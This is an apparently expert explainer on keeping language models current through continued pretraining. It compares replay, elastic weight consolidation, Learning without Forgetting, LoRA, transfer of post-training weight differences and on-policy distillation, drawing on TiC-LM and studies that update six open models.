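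Frequent updates are useful because language models can be worse at predicting newer text. A 2024 workshop version of *TiC-LM* tested DataComp-LM models, an open family trained on web text from before 2023. Their perplexity on nouns, which include most of the names in a text, was up to 45% higher on Wikipedia articles from 2024.

### Scoring every checkpoint on every month

A single test score cannot separate a model that has forgotten 2014 from one that never learned 2024. Li and colleagues therefore test checkpoints from different dates on held-out text from different months, which gives a table of losses with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each month of text. Some months are harder to predict than others whatever the model, so they subtract the loss of a reference model, the one retrained in July 2024:

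regret(i, j) = loss of checkpoint i on month j − loss of the reference model on month j

These differences form the regret matrix. A regret of zero means the updated model predicts a month's text as well as the reference model, and a negative regret means it predicts the text better. An invented example with three months shows how to calculate the scores from the matrix.

| Checkpoint | Regret on month 1 | Regret on month 2 | Regret on month 3 |
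|---|---|---|---|
| After month 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After month 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| After month 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal cells, where each checkpoint is tested on text from the month it has just learned, and is 0.03 here. The backward score averages the cells below the diagonal, which cover older text, and is about 0.063. The forward score averages the cells above the diagonal, where the text is newer than anything the checkpoint has trained on, and is 0.14. Lower is better for all three.

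The backward score reflects both how much the model has forgotten and how well it learned each month in the first place. In the example, regret on month 1 rises from 0.02 to 0.08, so the model has forgotten something, but a model that learned month 1 badly and forgot nothing could have the same backward score. The average also gives older months more weight, because the oldest month appears below the diagonal once for every later checkpoint, while the second-newest appears there only once.

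### Learning rates for a hundred updates

Every monthly update needs its own learning rate schedule. In the cyclic schedule, the rate rises to the same peak each month and then decays along a cosine curve. The autoregressive schedule also lowers the peak from one month to the next. As a result, later months disturb the model less, but it learns less from them.

Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the learning rate to its original peak, but Li and colleagues found that a much lower peak worked better for monthly updates. The length of the updates probably explains much of the difference. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed a model on the same data it had been trained on, its loss had not recovered after 50 billion tokens. Each monthly update here has less than 1 billion tokens, so the model has much less training in which to recover from the same kind of damage before the next update begins.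 Garg and colleagues, who used only seven long updates, got their best results by returning to the original peak each year, though they also found that skipping the gradual warm-up after the first year improved the results.

If the peak learning rate keeps falling, it eventually becomes too small for the model to learn, as Gupta and colleagues pointed out. The simulated decade has a known end, so its designers can spread the decay over 113 updates. A company that wants to keep updating a model indefinitely would at some point have to raise the rate again.

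### Dividing a month's training between past and present

With replay, a share a of each update goes to the current month, and the rest is divided equally among all earlier months. If an update has B tokens and the current month is number t, then

tokens from the current month = a · B

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − a) · B / (t − 1)

Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a, the current month's share of the tokens in each update. One keeps a at 1/2 throughout, and the other sets it to 1/t at month t, so that every month gets an equal share. At month 101 of the 220-billion-token run, setting a to 1/2 gives the current month about 487 million tokens and each of the 100 earlier months about 4.9 million. Setting it to 1/t gives each of the 101 months about 9.6 million.

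Even when an update draws equally on every month, older months get far more training over the whole run because later updates keep reusing them. Under the 1/t rule, by July 2024 the model has trained on about 4.2 billion tokens from the second month in the sequence, roughly 500 times as many as the 8.5 million from the last month. Under the 1/2 rule, the figures are 2.6 billion and 0.49 billion, a ratio of about five.

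The scores follow this arithmetic. With the 1/t rule and 220 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model in *TiC-LM* had a perplexity about 2% above the reference model's on older text (a backward score of 0.023), 8% above on text from the current month (an in-distribution score of 0.074) and 19% above on future text (a forward score of 0.178). The model retained what it had learned from older text well but was slow to learn from new text, which defeats much of the purpose of an update.

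Garg and colleagues had found a similar pattern in pictures and captions. Their test measures how often the right match ranks first, as a percentage. The table shows the results on their large dataset, along with the average over 28 undated standard tests.

| Method | Earlier years | Current year | 28 standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 52.6 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Half new, half old | 60.9 | 58.2 | 47.7 |
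| All years together | 62.1 | 57.3 | 48.0 |
| Retrained from scratch each year | 64.3 | 58.6 | 50.4 |

Using older data for half of the training mix recovers most of the performance lost by training on new data alone, with almost no loss on the current year. Increasing the share of older data further gains 1.2 points on earlier years and loses 0.9 on the current one. The retrained models still score better in every column, but they took four times as much compute.

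### Protecting important weights

Licences or expiry rules may prevent developers from keeping old text for replay. Li and colleagues also tested two methods that work from the old model instead. Both add a penalty to the loss and come from research on much smaller networks.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restrains the weights that mattered most before the update. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at DeepMind, with the formula

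loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_i,old)²

The sum runs over all the weights. The term in brackets is the distance a weight has moved from its old value, F_i is an estimate of how much the model's performance on the old data depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

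The estimates F_i come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes the usual calculation, in which the developer computes the gradient of the log-probability of each example in a sample of old data, squares it weight by weight and averages the results over the examples. For the small image classifiers in that study, 200 examples gave a stable estimate. The developer can then delete the old data, but has to store two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its F value.

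Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels of every image rearranged in a new fixed order. With ordinary training, the network lost the earlier skill. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of that skill but kept the network from learning the new version properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which varies the penalty by weight, let the network learn the new version while retaining the earlier skill.

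Treating the weights one at a time is also the method's weak point. In the two-weight model from the opening section, the old fact A is (1,1) → 2, the new fact B is (1,0) → 2, and both weights start at 1. They matter equally to A, so both have an F of 1. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, EWC minimises

½(w1 − 2)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

and ends at (1.5, 1). The output for B is then too low by 0.5 and the output for A too high by 0.5, exactly as if ordinary training had stopped halfway. Replay found (2, 0), which fits both facts. EWC rejects that solution because both weights have moved a long way, although the answer to A needs only their sum to stay at 2. A penalty that took pairs of weights into account would allow the move, but a model with 3 billion weights has about 4.5 billion billion such pairs.

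Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, shows that when a model is updated repeatedly, adding a separate penalty for every earlier task may count the earliest data more than once. Garg and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only changes from the previous step's weights. But the penalty then doesn't stop the weights from drifting slowly over years, because each month's changes are measured from weights that have already drifted.

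### Keeping the outputs close to the old model's

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) leaves the weights free and restrains what the model predicts. It needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

For a language model, v ranges over every possible next token, p(v) is the probability the old model gives v, and q(v) is the probability the new model gives v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

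Suppose a passage reaches the name of Pennsylvania's governor, and the old model gives Wolf a probability of 0.9 and Shapiro 0.1. An update moves both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) puts the old model first, and with that order the full loss for a language model is

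loss = loss on new text + λ · average of KL(old model ‖ new model)

where the average runs over the positions in the new text. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed the method for image classifiers. They also flattened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that the unlikely answers counted for more. The method needs no old data at all, but the old model has to process every new passage, and Garg and colleagues put the extra compute at 20%.

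Li and Hoiem warned that the new images might be a poor sample of what the old task covered. Their method still preserved the old skills well, in part because each old task had its own output layer, so the network could keep giving its old answer from one layer while it learned a new answer in another. A language model has only one set of next-token probabilities, so in the governor example the loss on new text pulls the model towards Shapiro while the penalty pulls it back towards Wolf. Nothing protects knowledge that the month's new text doesn't cover.

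Garg and colleagues had mixed results with LwF. On photographs from Flickr, it raised the score for the current year from 48.4 to 56.0 compared with training on new data alone, but lowered the score for earlier years from 42.2 to 36.6. On pictures from Reddit, it improved both scores slightly. Replaying an equal amount of old data did better on both collections and took less compute. In the monthly language model runs, too, neither penalty preserved performance on old web text as well as replay did.

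### How the updated models compare with the retrained ones

Replay at a fixed share of 1/2 with the autoregressive schedule gave the best results on general web text. With 440 billion tokens, a model updated this way roughly matched or beat the held-out loss of the retrained series, which used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

The saving depends on whether a developer needs a current model throughout the period or only at the end. The 1.16 trillion tokens were used to train seven models over eleven years. A developer who needed only a model current to July 2024 could train the last of the seven on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model took. Updating takes fewer tokens for developers who need a reasonably current model throughout, and it gives them a new one every month, while on a two-year timetable their model is about a year old on average.

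The match is also one of loss, which does not guarantee equal ability, as the MMLU gap in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests.

The value of replay varies across narrower subjects. Li and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia, on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites, and on the documentation of two programming libraries. Replay helped on mathematics questions and on NumPy, a long-established library for numerical work. It hurt on Stack Overflow, the site for programming questions, and on PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so the earliest three years of replayed pages contain nothing about it, and training on them leaves less training for newer pages. No method was best on every evaluation.

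A developer could replay different amounts of old text for different subjects, with more for mathematics and less for software. Dividing replay equally among months doesn't adjust for subject. It also replays as much text from 2013 as from last year, although later updates on recent crawls caused little net forgetting.

### Whether learning in order keeps facts current

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model knows who holds an office this year. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge directly in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, a study at the French research laboratory Kyutai. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in date order, from 2018 to 2025, without replay. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled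 order, as developers normally do when they retrain.

Their learning rate followed a schedule much like the open-ended ones Ibrahim and colleagues tested, with a separate decay for each year to produce a finished model. Each year had about 315 billion tokens, more than three hundred times the size of a monthly update in the smaller *TiC-LM* run.

The test consists of 7,167 facts about people, sport and organisations that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. A question might ask who coached the Charlotte Hornets in 2024, with coaches from neighbouring years among the wrong answers. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on facts from 2024, although its training data ran to that year. Each yearly checkpoint of the ordered model did best on facts from the year just before its data ended. The ordered model trailed the shuffled one in general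 ability for much of the run but caught up in the last third.

Fabre and colleagues attribute the shuffled model's weakness to the repetition of older facts across many crawls. If they are right, retraining on a shuffled mixture is a poor standard for accuracy on current facts, even if it is a good one for average loss. An updated model that only matched the shuffled model would still answer many questions with the old name.

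The model trained on text in chronological order forgot some older facts and had limited knowledge of recent ones. Given two possible answers to questions about 2024, it chose the correct one about 58% of the time. When it had to write the answer itself, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half. The two models' data also covered different years, so they differed in more than the order of the text.

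### The case for retraining every few years

*TiC-LM* compares updated models with retrained ones, but holds fixed most of what a developer would want to change by retraining. Both have the same architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Li and colleagues left the newest quality filter out of the data preparation. This allows a clean comparison of training methods. In practice, a developer who retrained from scratch in 2024 would use a newer design than in 2013, and only the retrained model would benefit from it.

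The clearest example is an architectural change called Canon layers, which are small additions to a network that pass information between neighbouring tokens. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these layers matched the ordinary version's MMLU score after about 30% fewer training tokens. Savings of this size often shrink when researchers tune the ordinary version more carefully, according to the same paper.

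Even taken at face value, a 30% saving would leave the retrained series using more tokens than the updated model. Its total would fall from 1.16 trillion tokens to about 0.81 trillion, still 1.8 times the updated model's 440 billion. A new design would have to save 62% to match the updated model. One improvement is unlikely to do that, but several over a decade might, and some changes also raise the best performance a model can reach.

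Better data is another reason to retrain. When Fabre and colleagues ran the final training phase of their 2021 checkpoint on text from 2024 instead of 2021, its average score on general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. An updated model can also benefit from better new text, but it cannot unlearn the poor text it started on. However, the filters used to select data can favour older material. Garg and colleagues found signs of this when they selected training pairs with existing CLIP models. On their largest dataset, this filtering raised scores on the standard tests by 6% but lowered scores on dated retrieval tests by more than 5%.

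The tokenizer is the hardest part to replace, because the model has learned a separate set of weights for every token. A tokenizer built mainly for English splits text in other languages into many short pieces, which take more time and compute to process. Researchers have tried adding tokens during continued pretraining, with varying results. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), two Llama models with tokens adapted to Estonian trained 26% faster. The 1-billion-parameter model scored about as well as before, and the 3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at translation and reading comprehension.

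Adding new tokens worked less well for Nepali. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) compares models trained on the same 2 gigabytes of Nepali and English with and without new tokens. The best extended tokenizer cut the number of tokens in a Nepali passage to 39% of the original count for a Llama model and 23% for a Qwen model, but both models predicted held-out Nepali better with their old tokenizers. The extended models trained for fewer steps because the same text made fewer tokens, and they had to learn the new tokens from little data. A longer run might close the gap, and a model trained from scratch would not have the problem.

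Another argument for retraining from scratch is that a network that starts from an existing model may be harder to change with new data than one that starts from random weights. Garg and colleagues, who call retraining the common practice for large models, cite studies that found this. Their own experiments showed little sign of it in the current year's scores, but a model trained for much longer might behave differently. The 3-billion-parameter model in *TiC-LM* trained on 220 billion tokens, or about 73 per parameter. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3, an open model of the same size, trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training, or more than 3,700 per parameter. That total is almost ten times the number of tokens used for the whole retrained series.

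Developers have so far used both approaches, with OpenAI training GPT-6 Astra from scratch and DeepSeek updating DeepSeek-V2. The approaches also combine well. In the 440-billion-token run, each monthly update takes about 1.9 billion tokens, so two years of updates take about 47 billion, roughly a fifth of the tokens used to train the last retrained model. A developer who retrains every two years to adopt a better design could therefore keep each model current between retrainings with about 20% more training.

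## Updating six open models with newer web pages

The ten-year simulation used small models trained for the purpose. Someone who wants a more current model would usually start from one that a developer has already published. Öncel, Ali and colleagues tried this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updating six open models with web pages from after their knowledge cutoffs.

The six models are OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. The new text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages scored for educational value. Pages scoring at least 4 form a strict selection of 6 billion tokens, and those scoring at least 3.5 form a broader one of 40 billion. The pages date from March 2024 to June 2025, or from August 2024 for Gemma, which has a later cutoff. The team added no old text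 for replay.

The test set, Daily Oracle, contains True/False and four-option questions generated from each day's news. For the five models with a December 2023 cutoff, about 25,000 questions concern events before the cutoff and 9,700 concern events after it.

The main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. F1 combines them:

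F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, and it penalises models that favour one answer too heavily. The correct answer is "yes" for 53.4% of the older True/False questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 53.4% but a Macro-F1 of only 0.35.

### What improved on average

Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events. The table gives the change for each model. Its last column covers extra questions about events more recent than any of the training text.

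| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | After cutoff | Before cutoff | After all training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

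On True/False questions about events after its cutoff, Gemma's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Much of the Macro-F1 gain came from a better balance between "yes" and "no" answers rather than from new knowledge.

Results on the extra questions suggest the same thing. The average score rose by 0.028, although no training page could have reported the events in them. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised the test material. It also means that a good part of the improvement after the cutoff may not come from learning particular events. More recent background knowledge or practice on similar text could also help a model guess next month's news. When the team wrote questions from articles in the training text, the gains were no larger than on Daily Oracle, where only about 1% of the questions come from such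 articles.

General ability barely changed on average, with every model's mean score over thirteen standard tests staying within 0.01 of its original value. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo 2 7B fell from 64% to 58% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic, but it rose from 79% to 84% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

### Replay that nobody arranged

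Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to overlap between web crawls. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier crawls. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but kept those between crawls, because removing them made the data worse. A model trained on a newer crawl is therefore also trained on a good deal of old content, which acts as replay.

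If most of the text was old, replay would make up far more than the 5% that Ibrahim and colleagues needed for a mild change of data. But the figure is based on addresses in the whole crawl rather than tokens in the filtered text, and a page at an old address may have changed. The team also didn't test the explanation by training without the repeated pages. They argue that nobody can build a fully separate dataset when developers keep their training data secret. OLMo 2's training data is public, though, so the comparison would be possible for those two models.

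Another, simpler explanation is that the models had little opportunity to forget, because six billion tokens is about 0.15% of what OLMo 2 had already trained on and the learning rates were low. Overlap was not enough to prevent forgetting over ten years of crawls, where Apple describes replay as crucial for general web text.

### Answers gained and answers lost

Average accuracy can stay the same while a model learns some answers and loses others. Öncel and colleagues therefore compared each model's answer to each question before and after the update. Acquisition is the share of questions whose answers went from wrong to right, and forgetting is the share whose answers went from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is acquisition minus forgetting.

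Even the models that learned most went from right to wrong on 9–16% of all the True/False questions. The paper describes these figures as shares of the answers the models originally had right, but they also count questions the models had always got wrong in the total. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that only a share of the once-correct answers measures how much correct behaviour a model lost. Dividing the figures by each model's original accuracy gives larger losses, shown in this table for True/False questions about events before the cutoff.

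| Model | Gained | Lost | Lost, as a share of once-correct answers | Loss expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 15% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 22% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 17% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 17% | 16% |

The row for OLMo 2 7B may be unreliable. It implies that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, but elsewhere the paper reports a rise of 7 points, from 62% to 69%.

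The last column applies a correction from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, then lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. A lucky guess before the update may become an unlucky one afterwards, and the expected share of such losses is

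(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) · (1 − accuracy after)

For OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, this comes to 0.45 × 0.38, or 17% of all questions, which is more than the 12.3% it actually lost. The same is true of every model here except Llama 3.1 8B, so guessing could account for most of the lost answers. But the formula also assumes that the guesses before and after are independent. A lightly updated model will often repeat its old guess, which makes the correction too strong, so True/False answers are a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has lost.

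Results for older events were weaker on questions with four options, where a correct guess is less likely than on True/False questions. Gemma had a net loss of 1.0 point on the four-option questions and Llama 3.2 3B a net loss of 2.6, so their average gains on older events came entirely from True/False questions.

Across 191 pairs of results from different models, learning rates, datasets and training methods, models that gained more answers also lost more. The correlation was 0.68, and the best-fitting line was

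forgetting = 0.60 · acquisition + 0.025

A model on this line that gains 20% of the questions loses 0.60 × 20 + 2.5 = 14.5%, for a net improvement of 5.5 points. Gains and losses are equal at 0.025/0.40, or 6.25%. An update that gains less than this leaves the model worse off overall. Above that point, the model loses about six answers for every ten more it gains. Eighty-two percent of the configurations gained more answers than they lost.

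The line describes a pattern across many runs and does not predict what any one model will do. Guessing also contributes to the pattern, since a model that changes many of its guesses will gain some correct answers and lose others. Öncel and colleagues favour a different explanation, interference of the kind seen in the two-weight model.

They conclude that the updates caused no catastrophic forgetting. This is correct compared with the 1989 arithmetic experiment, where the loss was total. But readers could easily take it to mean "no forgetting", which the answer-level results don't support. As Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. "Little net forgetting after one short update" would be a better summary.

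Harmon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about released models. They compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions made from them by continued pretraining on code or mathematics. After correcting for guessing, they found low to moderate forgetting, with somewhat less in larger models.

Öncel and colleagues also tested repeated updates. They split the new text into three half-year portions and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in order. Its score on events before the cutoff was 0.536 at the start and 0.552, 0.550 and 0.535 after the three rounds. The final model was about as good as one trained on all the text at once. So the damage did not build up over three rounds, though this model had not learned much from a single update either.

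### Learning rate and data quality

To find the best learning rate, the team trained Gemma at rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Daily Oracle scores peaked at around 0.00003 and were below the original model's at the highest rate. The average over the general tests kept rising with the learning rate, from 0.46 to 0.52. Öncel and colleagues conclude that the best learning rates for recalling facts and for general ability differ by about a factor of ten.

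The general average is doubtful evidence for this. Most of the increase came from three of the thirteen tests, and Gemma had started with unusually low scores on two of those. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Gemma scored 43%, while the other two 1-billion-parameter models scored 92% and 96%. Gemma's BoolQ score rose from 38% to 62%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Its arithmetic score fell from 55% to 47%. The higher rate may have taught Gemma to handle the format of a few tests while making it worse at other things.

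Training on more text made little difference to scores. Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well with the strict selection of 6 billion tokens as with the broader one of 40 billion, and OLMo 2 1B gained only 0.02 from the larger set. Training Gemma on the strict selection seven times was hardly better than training it once. Scores levelled off within the first third of the run in the two models that the team tracked during training.

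The experiments mostly tested quantity, though Öncel and colleagues summarise the result as quality mattering more than quantity. Both selections had passed a demanding filter, and they did not train on 6 billion tokens of ordinary web text for comparison, so the results don't show how much the filter helped. The advice to keep updates short still holds for these models.

### Training a small addition with LoRA

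Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to update a model without changing its original weights. A network's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the addition. A higher rank lets the addition store more of what the model learns. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, B and A together have about 1.05 million, a sixteenth as many. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

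For Gemma, the best LoRA runs at ranks 128 and 256 matched ordinary training on Daily Oracle, while those at rank 32 fell slightly short. The team repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary training raised its score on questions from after the cutoff from 0.484 to 0.540. LoRA raised it to 0.534 at rank 256 and 0.525 at rank 128, or about 90% and 75% of that gain. LoRA took just as long to train, because every passage still has to go through the whole network, but it needed less memory. A developer can also undo the update by removing the weights LoRA added.

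In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of ordinary training. Gemma's best learning rates fit this, at 0.0003 with LoRA and 0.00003 without it. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA falls behind ordinary training when a dataset exceeds what the added matrices can hold, so LoRA's success with 6 billion tokens may not carry over to much longer updates.

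A model can lose old abilities even when its original weights stay fixed, because the added weights change its output. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, a LoRA model scored 0.617 on its earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 for a model trained the ordinary way. The two methods scored almost the same after training on mathematical text. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), models trained on six tasks in a row forgot more of the earlier tasks with low-rank LoRA than with high-rank LoRA or ordinary training.

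### Whether heavily trained models learn less

The gains after the cutoff differed widely between models, and Öncel and colleagues link this to how heavily each had been pretrained. OLMo 2 7B, pretrained on 555 tokens per parameter, gained the most, while Llama 3.2 1B, with 7,260, got slightly worse. The other models fell between these two, with smaller gains at higher ratios, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained much less than its ratio would suggest.

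Six models are too few to establish this pattern, and leaving one out makes it look clearer than it is. With all six, the rank correlation between tokens per parameter and gain is −0.63, which could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.16). Repeating two of the runs changed their results by up to 0.015, more than the gap between some neighbouring models. The families also differ in data, design and tokenizers. Within the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 families, the model with fewer tokens per parameter is also the larger one, so size could explain the difference just as well. Separating these causes requires controlled tests that vary the length of pretraining.

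The learning rates also complicate the main comparison, because each model's result comes from its best-performing rate and the team tried more rates on some models than on others. At 0.000001, a rate the team used on all six models, the average gain after the cutoff was only about 0.02 based on the published scores, half the headline figure. OLMo 2 7B gained 0.08 and OLMo 2 1B gained 0.045, but none of the others gained more than 0.015. Gemma hardly changed at this rate. It appears among the most adaptable models in the main results, where its rate was thirty times as high.

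Using the same learning rate for every model is not necessarily fairer, because different models train best at different rates. But the comparison suggests that the two OLMo 2 models differ from the others. They were also the only ones the team trained with OLMo's own software, and the same nominal learning rate may not have had the same effect there as in the program used for the other models.

Öncel and colleagues also tested the general result, though not the link with pretraining, on three Qwen3 models. They assumed a cutoff date because Qwen's developers do not publish one, and they did not search for the best learning rate. All three models improved, by 0.03 to 0.05 on data from after the assumed cutoff and by 0.01 to 0.02 on data from before it.

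### Post-training the updated model

An updated base model still needs post-training to become an assistant. Öncel and colleagues applied the same post-training to the original and updated versions of OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. They then tried adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

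OLMo's gain from the update persisted after post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the updated version answered 53% of the Daily Oracle questions correctly, compared with 48% for the version without the update. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the figures were 54% and 48%.

The results for Llama were mixed. In the best case, the update raised Macro-F1 after supervised fine-tuning from 0.37 to 0.47 on four-option questions about events after the cutoff. On True/False questions, Macro-F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47 although accuracy rose slightly, so the model must have favored one answer more than before. DPO made the updated Llama very slightly worse. Two models and differences of around a point are too little evidence to tell whether DPO interacts consistently with an update.

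### Adding the old post-training to the new base

Repeating post-training after every update is expensive, and many people who could update an open model lack the data to do it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a shortcut that requires no training at all:

new assistant = new base + (old assistant − old base)

The subtraction and addition are done weight by weight. If post-training raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, and the same weight is 1.1 in the new base, it becomes 1.3 in the new assistant. This works only if both base models have the same architecture.

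Lin and colleagues took the difference between the Llama 3.0 8B assistant and its base and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base. They compared the result with Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant.

| Test | Old assistant | New base | New base plus difference | Meta's new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
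| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

The sum follows instructions well, but on most tests it scores about the same as the old assistant. Meta's new assistant is far better at competition mathematics, which suggests that Meta improved its post-training in ways an old weight difference doesn't include. Matching the old assistant may be enough for someone who only wants to add newer knowledge. However, these tests don't cover recent events, so they don't show whether the sum would keep the facts an update had added.

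Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested the same method at Meta. With 70-billion-parameter models, the summed model reached about 95% of the new assistant's average performance. They also recommend the method after continued pretraining. To see why it might work, they compared weight differences from several kinds of post-training and found that those from unrelated data were nearly perpendicular. If an update and post-training also change the weights in mostly separate directions, adding the two changes should cause little interference.

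The method fails when the two bases differ too much. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B and trained each on the same mathematics examples. The final base scored 65.5% on GSM8K. Adding the weight difference from a checkpoint halfway through mid-training raised this to 77.1%, slightly better than the 75.5% from training the final base directly. Adding the difference from an early pretraining checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%. A short update at a low learning rate should change a model's weights only slightly, so the method is promising for such updates.

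A sum that scores poorly can also serve as a starting point for further training. Lin and colleagues trained the model that had scored 19.6% on the mathematics examples, and it reached 78.6%, about three points more than the final base had reached with the same training.

### Using the old assistant as a teacher

Another way to avoid repeating post-training is to update the assistant itself and then repair the damage. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, on the company's internal documents. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was ordinary chat with answers written by the original Qwen3-8B, the IFEval score fell only to 79%, but the knowledge score reached only 36%. Training with LoRA did not prevent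 forgetting, and the model learned less.

The researchers then used the original assistant as a teacher. In distillation, one model learns to match another's predictions. Here the updated model wrote its own answers to general chat prompts, and for every token it received a penalty of

ln(probability under the updated model) − ln(probability under the original assistant)

If the updated model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gave it 0.1, the penalty was ln 5, about 1.6. The average penalty over the updated model's own text is the KL divergence with the updated model first, whereas Learning without Forgetting puts the original model first. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has written, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

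| Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability and also raised the knowledge score, although this stage used no company documents. Thinking Machines suggest alternating between the two stages to keep a model up to date. They tested only one round, with one model and one set of documents, and started from a model already trained as an assistant. A developer who has updated a base model would first have to make it able to answer chat prompts, perhaps by adding the old weight difference. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 use distillation to deal with the same problem of lost abilities between stages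 of reinforcement learning.

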